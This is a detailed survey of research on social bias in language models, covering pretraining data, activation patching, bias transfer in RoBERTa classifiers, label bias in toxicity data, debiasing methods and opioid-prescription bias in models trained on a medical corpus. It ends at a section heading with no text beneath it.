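Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. Every removal that the researchers examined raised both that score and the StereoSet score for religion. The one model trained on the full corpus probably scored low on these two small sets of questions by chance, since it is hard to see why computer code, Reddit and FLAN would each reduce the same two biases.

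Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by the same quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, both scores rose. Chance could explain the difference in direction on CrowS-Pairs, because there was only one model per recipe and changing the seed alone moved the smaller Pythia models' scores by almost 4 points.

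The narrowest selection reduced bias scores the most. Training on only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about 7 points, well outside the margin of error, and the StereoSet score by 2. Keeping the top 10% gave smaller reductions on both tests. This is the study's best evidence that narrower pretraining data can reduce upstream bias, although training on FineWeb-Edu, another educational selection, gave much the same scores as training on the broad corpora.

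Even the large reduction may have a drawback that tests using sentence pairs cannot detect. FineWeb-Edu, for example, contains almost no African American Language, so a model trained on such text may repeat fewer stereotypes about a group but also understand less of what its members write. That would shift the bias rather than reduce it, but the researchers did not test the models on dialects.

### Inside the model

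The scores show that post-training leaves most stereotyped preferences in place, but not whether the model still produces them in the same way. To find out, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which locates the parts of a model that contribute to a result. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. The method runs each sentence three times:

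1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", so that the model loses much of the cue for the stereotype.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

In each run they measure the model's preference, which is the average difference in log probability per token between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The effect of an activation is the share of the lost preference that it brings back:

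effect = (patched preference − corrupted preference) ÷ (clean preference − corrupted preference)

Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's gender preference was 0.241 without noise. Adding noise reduced it to about 0.145, and restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered 70% of that drop.

The researchers then compared the models, and small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training. The important activations were in much the same places. The researchers also patched activations from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, and the reverse. At the group word in the first layer, this had nearly the same effect as using the model's own activations, differing by at most 0.024. However, post-training changed the strength of some preferences. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama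 3.2, although the fall was within the margin of error.

This suggests that post-training adjusts an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. However, post-training barely changed the models. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the typical similarity before and after was at least 0.987 in all three families. Activations from before and after post-training might therefore be interchangeable for almost any behaviour. A comparison with a behaviour unrelated to bias would have shown whether stereotypes are unusually persistent.

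The same numbers show a weakness in the sentence pairs. Scrambling the group word so that OLMo 2 could no longer read it properly removed only about 40% of the model's preference for gender stereotypes. Other clues in the sentence may account for some of the rest, but the model may also assign a higher probability to the stereotyped word whoever the sentence describes.

### Whether debiasing has to happen in pretraining

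The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. They show that ordinary post-training leaves average scores on these tests nearly unchanged. The researchers did not try post-training designed to reduce stereotypes, and other work has changed models' behaviour with small datasets written for that purpose. They also did not test a method for removing bias during pretraining. The closest they came was comparing data recipes, where most changes had small or inconsistent effects.

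The tests are also flawed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes in such datasets, describes considerable noise in both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and cleans up both before using them. *CrowS-Pairs* reports that 80% of its own examples passed a validity check, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. One StereoSet pair contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one, and it is unclear what harm a model does by rating the first more likely. Invalid pairs add noise to every score, which makes small differences between checkpoints or datasets harder to interpret.

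Yahia and colleagues tried to check their results with BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, but the smaller models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, even after post-training. Because BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, choosing the same letter every time gives a bias score near zero, whether or not the model is biased. The results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use, since the largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters and the patching experiments only used models of up to about 1.5 billion.

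Post-training can have a large effect on the gender of characters when a model writes freely. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked Olmo 3 7B for stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. A second model classified the worker's gender in each of 9,600 stories. After three successive stages of post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. If half the workers in an occupation were women in the pretrained model's stories, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%.

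The ranking of occupations remained stereotyped, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models made the worker a woman more often than in US employment figures, and the gap grew with each stage. The example answers used in post-training do not explain the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. These results are consistent with Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotypes survive post-training, but they also show a large change in the gender of the characters in the models' stories.

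Another way to separate the stages is to swap the fine-tuning data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One example is preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Only a few of the biases, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are social.

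The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three different seeds for each combination and calculated 32 bias scores for each resulting model. If fine-tuning causes the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar scores, whereas if pretraining causes them, models that share a pretrained base should.

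The pretrained base mattered more than the dataset. The researchers compared ways of grouping the models with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. Still, 0.104 indicates only a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the researchers cannot attribute the result to the text alone.

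The evidence on social bias is weaker. Average stereotyping scores were close to zero for all four combinations of model and dataset, so there was little average stereotyping to explain. Scores for favouring one's own group varied widely with the random seed. Three versions of T5 fine-tuned on the same Flan data scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, neither pretrained OLMo nor pretrained T5 had a belief bias score significantly different from zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo averaged −0.20 with one dataset and −0.23 with the other, while T5 averaged 0.10 and 0.08. The direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, but the bias became visible only after fine-tuning.

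## Classifiers built on RoBERTa: whether bias comes from pretraining or from the task dataset

If a model learns most of its stereotypes early in pretraining, every classifier built from it might inherit them. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call this the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into its fine-tuned versions and cause harm in the tasks they are used for.

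If the hypothesis is right, the developer of a pretrained model could remove the bias once for every later use, which would save a lot of work because many products are built on a few pretrained models. If it is wrong, each employer or website that fine-tunes a model has to look for bias in its own dataset.

### Two tasks, each measured upstream and downstream

Steed and colleagues found no earlier research on how far fine-tuned systems inherit social bias from pretrained models, so they tested this directly with RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, they added a final layer that outputs a category and trained the model on labelled examples.

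In the first task, the classifier had to work out a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset contains over 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations. The researchers used a version without pronouns, which left the classifier with indirect clues to gender such as the word "mother". They measured downstream bias separately for each occupation:

true positive rate ratio = true positive rate for she/her biographies ÷ true positive rate for he/him biographies

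The ratio for surgeons was well below 1, so a recruiter using the classifier to find surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men. To measure upstream bias, the researchers compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", adjusting for how likely each pronoun was when the occupation was hidden.

In the second task, the classifier had to recognise toxic comments. The dataset has just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which annotators had marked as toxic or not. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", the researchers measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that contained the term. To measure bias in the pretrained model, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about people described by each term, and scored how negative the 20 most likely words were.

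### Changing the pretrained model

The researchers then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In some runs they replaced its weights with random ones, which removed the effect of pretraining. In others they added random noise to its word embeddings or applied SentDebias, a method that finds the direction in the embeddings associated with a bias and subtracts it. They also altered the task datasets. The table shows how closely the resulting pattern of downstream bias across occupations or identity terms correlated with the pattern in the unaltered classifier.

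| Change | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times its standard strength | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of each pronoun per occupation | 0.94 | – |
| No comments with identity terms | – | 0.93 |
| No pretraining and no comments with identity terms | – | 0.09 |

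An occupation classifier that had never seen the pretraining text was unfair in almost the same occupations as the pretrained one. SentDebias reduced bias in the pretrained model as intended, but the classifier still recognised he/him surgeons 1.3 times as often as she/her surgeons. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the term "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

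### What the regression adds

Upstream and downstream bias did go together in the unaltered model, with correlations of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. But the same culture produced both the pretraining text and the biographies, so the two could correlate even if neither caused the other. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate them:

log(true positive rate ratio) = β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model

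They estimated β₂ at 0.633, so if the share of she/her biographies in an occupation is 10 percentage points higher, the predicted ratio is 6.5% higher (a factor of e^0.0633). Upstream bias had far less influence. A reduction of 0.3, as SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. In the unaltered model, upstream bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the ratio, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50%.

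The toxicity results are less one-sided, with false positives associated with both dataset bias and upstream bias. The false positive rate was 6.3% higher when the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was 10 points higher, and 3.7% higher when upstream negativity was one standard deviation higher. Those figures pool several altered versions of RoBERTa. In the unaltered model, the coefficients were almost equal, at 0.650 for the dataset and 0.591 for upstream bias. Steed and colleagues conclude that upstream repair is "mostly futile" in the cases they studied, which fits the occupation results better than the toxicity results.

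### Why rebalancing the dataset did not help

The researchers discarded biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation, in steps from no correction to equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies. The gaps between the pronouns barely changed at any step, although the regression suggests that balancing the biographies would reduce them.

Steed and colleagues explain that the share of she/her biographies is only a proxy for bias in the dataset. Rebalancing changes the number of biographies of each kind but not what they say. Suppose that he/him biographies of surgeons tend to list operations and hospital posts, while she/her biographies say more about teaching and patient care. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both could still learn that operations are the best sign of a surgeon, and it would still miss women who don't mention them. In the original dataset, occupations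 with few women may be the ones where women's biographies differ most from the typical one. If so, the share of she/her biographies would predict the gap without causing it.

For the toxicity task, the researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, so the classifier could learn nothing about those terms during fine-tuning. The pretrained version still had nearly the same biases, and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult. A version without pretraining did not have this bias when the comments were removed, but restoring even a few that contained the term was enough to bring it back.

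In this task, either pretraining or the task dataset could produce the bias on its own, which is why removing only one source had so little effect. Removing both is not practical, because the toxicity classifier was right only 67.4% of the time without pretraining, compared with 94.3% with it.

### Toxicity labels as a source of bias

These measurements treat the annotators' labels in the task dataset as correct, so they cannot detect bias in those labels. The best-known example of label bias involves African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that researchers later used to audit C4. The likelihood that a tweet was in African American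 English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

The researchers trained a classifier on each collection, using small neural networks that started from ready-made word embeddings rather than a pretrained language model like RoBERTa. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. If annotators had marked some harmless tweets as offensive, the true error rates for African American English were higher, because the calculation counts those tweets as correctly flagged.

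The classifiers showed the same pattern on new data. In a collection of 56 million tweets, they flagged tweets in African American English more than twice as often as those in White-aligned English. Among Twitter users who had stated their race in a survey, the classifiers labeled tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white users.

A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets in one dialect might have contained more abuse. The smaller collection, for instance, began with a search for terms from a list of hate speech. Sap and colleagues therefore showed the same 1,351 tweets to separate groups of workers and told some groups the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell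 from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers had either piece of information.

The labels depended partly on what annotators assumed about the speaker. The experiment cannot show which rating was right, and some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators were white, so few were likely to speak the dialect.

Later work supports the finding. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all the classifiers tended to flag African American English at substantially higher rates. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examines how annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American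 English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A moderation tool trained on such labels could silence Black users and leave up abuse aimed at them, even if the pretrained model was fair.

### Upstream repairs that partly last

SentDebias is only one kind of repair. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already had more success by repairing RoBERTa through an extra round of fine-tuning. They first trained it to detect hate speech with a penalty for relying on group names such as "Muslim":

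loss = classification error + α × sum of (importance of each listed word)²

A word's importance is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then discarded the final layer and fine-tuned the model on new data without the penalty, as an outside developer might.

One test used two halves of a collection of posts from the social network Gab, one for each round of training. With the penalty only in the first round, the final classifier correctly accepted 81.4% of harmless New York Times sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 75.4% when neither round included the penalty. On the Gab posts, the gap in false positive rates between posts with group names and all posts fell only from 37.4 to 34.3 points. Classifiers that had the penalty in their final training did better, accepting 84.1% of the newspaper sentences and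 reducing the gap on Gab posts to 18.7 points.

Steed and colleagues consider the repair consistent with their own results, since it shows that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. The Gab test used the same task in both rounds, but Jin and colleagues also repaired models on one dataset and fine-tuned them on a different dataset or task. They found that the benefit generally carried over, though it was less stable when they tried to correct several kinds of bias in a single model.

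Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tried to reduce bias in newer models before fine-tuning them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. For Llama, the average gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.560 to 0.059. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records, and compared them with versions that had not had the earlier training.

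Gender gaps narrowed in 23 of 27 comparisons, and the direction of this result supports the bias transfer hypothesis. But most of the improvements were much smaller than the upstream one. On the income task, the gap between the rates at which Llama predicted a high salary for men and for women fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. On the credit task, two of Llama's three fairness measures got worse after the upstream repair. One of them, which compares error rates, rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

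### Prompting, where the bias does transfer

Many developers never fine-tune a model but adapt it by prompting, which means writing instructions and perhaps a few examples into the input without changing the model's weights. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple argued that results like those for RoBERTa had encouraged a dangerous assumption that bias in a pretrained model does not matter once the model is adapted. They tested prompting on four causal language models, which predict the next token from the text before it: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

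They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which worker the pronoun refers to. Half the sentences are ambiguous, so neither answer is better. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated:

selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate of choosing it with a female pronoun

The scores were calculated once from the model's plain next-token predictions and again after prompting it with a multiple-choice question, with or without three worked examples. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. On question-answering tests about other traits, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

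A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias can still differ. A plain prompt reduced the average size of the bias in Llama 3 70B from 22.0% to 9.9%. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations, reduced it from 27.8% to 15.1%, although the correlation was still 0.91. Another debiasing prompt reduced the same model's bias to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69. With that prompt, the correlation was still 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

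The findings for prompting and for fine-tuning can both be true. Prompting changes no weights and supplies few examples or none, so it does little to counter the associations from pretraining. Fine-tuning on the biographies changed RoBERTa's weights, and the biographies contained a strong pattern of their own. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same measure before and after prompting, whereas the RoBERTa experiments used two different tests. A high correlation is easier to find with a single measure. Their models also differ in design from RoBERTa and are at least 50 times larger, so the method of adaptation may not explain the whole difference in findings.

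Sivakumar and colleagues recommend making pretrained models fairer, but they did not test this by reducing a model's bias and then prompting it. They state that their results show correlation, not causation. Their advice is plausible for prompting, where there is no task dataset to introduce bias, but it still needs to be tested with the kind of intervention that Steed and colleagues carried out.

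### Changing how a model learns from its dataset

Two studies from 2026 return to fine-tuning and vary what the model learns from it. Small datasets written to change a model's behaviour, such as PALMS, are one approach. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, instead kept the dataset fixed and changed the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. Their method builds on an alternative that minimises the error of the worst-off group:

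ordinary training: minimise the average error over all examples

worst-group training: minimise the largest of the groups' average errors

The method, called RobustDebias, sorts sentences into groups automatically, gives extra weight to rarer types of bias and trains on the largest errors in each group. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including RoBERTa, to fill in hidden words in 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion. RoBERTa preferred the stereotype in 65.1% of StereoSet items after ordinary training and 54.9% after RobustDebias, where 50% is neutral. RobustDebias did not reduce the model's ability to prefer meaningful words over meaningless ones. For BERT, an older model of the same kind, the figures were 59.2% and 52.3%.

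The make-up of the dataset still affected the results. When the researchers added many more sentences about age, body type and ability, BERT's score rose to 63.9% with ordinary training and 56.5% with RobustDebias. These differences are large for a stereotype test, but the researchers did not test the models on decisions about people. In the RoBERTa experiments, upstream scores also improved, but the classifiers did not become much fairer.

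The other study varied the share of biased data. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026) covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them. This could suit hospitals, for example, but nobody can inspect the whole dataset.

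The researchers simulated three organisations. Those with clean data had ordinary instructions and answers, and those with biased data had stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other traits. The table shows how far each model's CrowS-Pairs score was from the neutral value of 50 when the server simply averaged the changes.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All clean | One of three biased | Two of three biased | All biased |
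|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.7 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.0 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.5 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.3 |

Clean data gave the lowest bias scores, as expected, but scores were higher when one of the three organisations was biased than when all three were. StereoSet showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty reconciling conflicting signals, but this is a guess. The differences are also small, and the scores are averages of three runs, reported without margins of error. Changing the random seed alone moved the Pythia models' CrowS-Pairs scores by more than these differences.

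Each model kept most of its original bias whatever data it was fine-tuned on, which fits the evidence that stereotypes form early in pretraining. Ordinary, non-federated fine-tuning sometimes had a larger effect. When the researchers updated all of Llama 3's weights on clean data, its distance from neutral fell from 19.7 to 13.7 points on CrowS-Pairs, but only from 17.8 to 16.9 on StereoSet.

Zhao and colleagues also report that bias was 5% to 7% higher when every organisation held a mixture of clean and biased data than when only some organisations held the biased data. Their figures do not consistently support this. With FedAdam, one of the three methods they tested for combining the changes, the mixed data gave lower bias scores for all four models on both tests.

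The researchers propose that the server test each organisation's version of the model for bias and give less weight to the more biased ones. With simple averaging and one biased organisation, this reduced Llama 3's distance from neutral on CrowS-Pairs from 21.1 to 20.0 points and Phi-3's from 18.8 to 16.3. The weights were based on parts of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which the researchers also used to judge the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

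## HC4: a medical corpus compared with two web corpora

Unlike the RoBERTa experiments, which altered the weights of a pretrained model, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied the training text itself in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. The team, at the Abu Dhabi health company M42, trained nine small models from scratch, three on medical research and six on web text. Most developers of medical models adapt a general-purpose model instead. Keeping the medical and web text separate makes the experiment an unusually direct test of whether a medical corpus produces a fairer model.

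### What HC4 contains and leaves out

The medical corpus, HC4 (Healthcare Comprehensive Commons Corpus), has 35.7 million documents and 89 billion tokens. Nearly all of it is research literature.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found through OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work | 38.80 | 43.6% |
| Articles from the Semantic Scholar research corpus | 35.84 | 40.2% |
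| Abstracts | 7.45 | 8.4% |
| Open-access publishers and preprint servers | 6.88 | 7.7% |
| Medical wikis | 0.07 | 0.08% |
| Clinical guidelines | 0.03 | 0.03% |

Maslenkova and colleagues kept only English documents with licences that allow commercial use, which excludes most articles in subscription journals and open articles that permit only non-commercial reuse. The filter for medical relevance was looser. In the Semantic Scholar portion, articles outside the PubMed database could qualify under physics or engineering as well as medicine, and the part of HC4 that M42 has released includes papers on particle physics and drone imaging.

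People appear in HC4 mainly as research participants or as the subjects of case reports, and none of its sources is a collection of patient records or patients' own accounts. A community that researchers rarely recruit, or whose doctors publish in Spanish or Chinese, will therefore appear rarely. Researchers who mention ethnicity in a medical paper are often comparing groups, for instance on rates of disease or quality of care. A model could learn from such papers to associate a group with illness without encountering a slur. Maslenkova and colleagues did not count how often each group appears in HC4 or in what context, so nobody knows how strong these effects are.

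Only about one in 3,000 of HC4's tokens comes from clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do for a given condition. The corpus is therefore a much better record of what researchers have studied than of how doctors should treat a patient.

### Nine models on equal amounts of text

The researchers compared HC4 with FineWeb and SlimPajama. SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated collection of mostly web text. They sampled 89 billion tokens from each to match HC4's size. They trained three models with different architectures, or network designs, on each corpus: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Llama 3 (141 million) and Mistral (179 million). They trained each model for a single pass through its corpus.

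The Llama model trained on HC4 was much better at predicting its own kind of text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 11.8, compared with 19.5 for FineWeb and 19.7 for SlimPajama. Maslenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to HC4's uniform subject and style, which make the next token easier to predict, so the lower perplexity does not mean the model is better. The same uniformity affects the first of their two bias tests.

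### The general test: sentiment about people on Wikipedia

The first test uses BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings that Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took from English Wikipedia. Each opening is six to nine words long and mentions a person, profession, religion or political ideology, as in "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". The model writes the rest, and a classifier labels the result as positive, neutral or negative.

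Maslenkova and colleagues used only the openings about gender and race, and compared each model's sentences with the original Wikipedia sentences. The originals already differed by group. The classifier rated as negative 4.4% of those about men, 2.9% of those about women, and 12.6% of those about Hispanic and Latino Americans.

The three HC4 models showed no statistically significant change in sentiment for either gender, while some of the web-trained models generated sentences about men that were significantly more positive than Wikipedia's. On ethnicity, the HC4 models' text was generally more neutral than Wikipedia's, while the FineWeb models' text tended to be more positive about every group. Maslenkova and colleagues suggest that HC4 may portray groups in a more balanced way.

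The style of HC4 could produce the same result. Dhamala and colleagues tested CTRL, a model that uses a code at the start of the prompt to select which part of its training data to imitate. Its text was less emotional with the code for Wikipedia than with the codes for two Reddit forums where people post opinions and passing thoughts. The model was the same in each case, so the sentiment score depends partly on the kind of writing. Research papers have a flat tone, and a model trained on them would probably describe an actor in that tone whatever the actor's background.

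A model can also leave Wikipedia's sentiment unchanged without treating groups alike. If it copied the gap between 4.4% and 2.9% exactly, it would show no shift. The HC4 models' move towards neutral text was most consistent for European Americans, who already had the most neutral Wikipedia sentences. Group size may explain this. BOLD has 4,839 openings about European Americans and only 103 about Hispanic and Latino Americans, so a shift of the same size is far more likely to reach significance for European Americans.

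*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, adds that BOLD is limited to English and inherits whatever biases Wikipedia has. A more basic problem for a medical model is that BOLD's gender openings are all about actors, so they are a poor guide to how the model would describe patients.

### How the opioid test works

The second test concerns prescriptions for pain, where doctors' decisions have long differed by patients' race. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of US emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller.

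Maslenkova and colleagues took cases from MedQA, a collection of more than 12,000 medical exam questions, and kept those in which the patient was in pain. One case describes a 39-year-old woman with fevers, chills and pain in the lower left abdomen. They cut each case off after the sentence that mentioned the pain and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They then used GPT-4o to rewrite each case with different demographic labels, such as "Asian woman", and prepared a control version without the label. There were 72 cases for ethnicity, 65 for age and 64 for gender.

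The test does not ask the models for a decision. It compares the probability that a drug's name comes next in the two versions:

ratio for one case = P(drug | group named) ÷ P(drug | group not named)

The researchers take the median ratio across all the cases and use a statistical test to check whether the difference from the control is consistent. They do this for nine opioids, including morphine and oxycodone, and for ten names of other painkillers. Then they count:

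Net Bias Prescription Score = drugs significantly more likely − drugs significantly less likely

Suppose naming a group makes five opioids significantly more likely and one significantly less likely, and has no clear effect on the other three. The score is 5 − 1 = +4, which Maslenkova and colleagues would call overprescription. A negative score is underprescription. With nine opioids, the score can range from −9 to +9.

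The score leaves out the size of each change. If each of the six affected drugs in the invented example starts with a probability of 1%, and five rise to 1.02% while the sixth falls to 0.5%, their combined probability drops from 6% to 5.6%. The score is still +4, although the model has become less likely to name an opioid.

### Results by ethnicity

Adding an ethnic label usually made opioids more likely in the HC4 models and less likely in the web-trained ones, with many exceptions. The table shows opioid scores for four of the seven groups, calculated from the counts that Maslenkova and colleagues published.

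| Corpus and architecture | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian | Middle Eastern or North African | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4, GPT-2 | −3 | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| HC4, Llama | +9 | +4 | +9 | +3 |
| HC4, Mistral | +6 | 0 | +5 | +1 |
| SlimPajama, GPT-2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| SlimPajama, Llama | +6 | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| SlimPajama, Mistral | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| FineWeb, GPT-2 | −9 | −5 | −9 | −7 |
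| FineWeb, Llama | +8 | −5 | +3 | +6 |
| FineWeb, Mistral | −3 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

For Black patients, the HC4 models scored +2, +7 and +1. GPT-2 scored −7 when trained on SlimPajama and −8 when trained on FineWeb. Both scores are closer to the undertreatment found in real hospitals. So the models trained on the medical corpus did not reproduce that disparity, at least on this measure.

The largest HC4 scores are for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients. With the Llama architecture, both labels made all nine opioids significantly more likely. They also made nine of the ten non-opioid painkiller names more likely, so the labels seem to have made the model more likely to name a painkiller of any kind, rather than to replace mild drugs with stronger ones.

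Bias scores sometimes differed more by architecture than by corpus. For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, the Llama models had high positive scores on all three corpora, and the GPT-2 models had negative scores on all three. Maslenkova and colleagues leave the cause open. It may be chance rather than architecture, because they tested only one model for each combination of architecture and corpus, and the Pythia models' bias scores varied when only the random seed changed. Training several copies of each model with different seeds would show how much of the difference is chance.

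All three HC4 models made opioids more likely for White patients too, because the scores compare each group with a patient whose ethnicity is not stated. Part of each score therefore reflects the effect of mentioning ethnicity at all. Comparing the groups with each other shows unequal treatment more clearly. In the HC4 Llama model, for example, the label "White" made four of the nine opioids more likely and one less likely, while the label for American Indian or Alaska Native patients made all nine more likely.

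### Results by age and gender

The three architectures agreed much better on age. The table lists the opioid scores for the youngest and oldest patients.

| Corpus | Children: GPT-2, Llama, Mistral | Elderly patients: GPT-2, Llama, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| HC4 | +5, +5, +3 | −2, −4, −2 |
| SlimPajama | +1, +2, +2 | +3, 0, +5 |
| FineWeb | +1, −4, +1 | +4, 0, +1 |

All three HC4 models, but none of the six web-trained models, underprescribed opioids to elderly patients. The HC4 models also had the highest scores for children. This is the experiment's best evidence that the corpus changed the pattern of bias, since the direction of the bias does not depend on the architecture.

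It is unclear whether this change is harmful. Opioids carry particular risks for older people, and a model trained on medical research might have learned sensible caution. But *Disparities in Postoperative Pain Management*, a review of research on pain after surgery, warns that worry about side effects can lead clinicians to overlook older patients' pain. The lower probability of opioids could reflect either sensible caution or this tendency to overlook pain. The higher scores for children are harder to explain as caution.

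The gender results are the hardest to reconcile with BOLD, where the HC4 models showed no significant shift in sentiment by gender. The same models' opioid scores for women and men were −3 and 0 with GPT-2, +1 and +5 with Llama, and +7 and +3 with Mistral. The two scores were 3 or 4 points apart in every HC4 model, compared with 0 to 3 points in the web-trained models. Women had the lower score in two of the HC4 models and the higher score in the third, so the medical corpus did not consistently favour either gender.

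On the opioid test, the HC4 models were as sensitive to demographic labels as the others, but often in a different direction. A developer who had run only BOLD could have concluded that HC4 was the fairer corpus. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes a similar mismatch in research on ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes. The model showed little bias in itself but produced unequal outcomes when researchers applied it to real-world data.

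### No right answer to compare with

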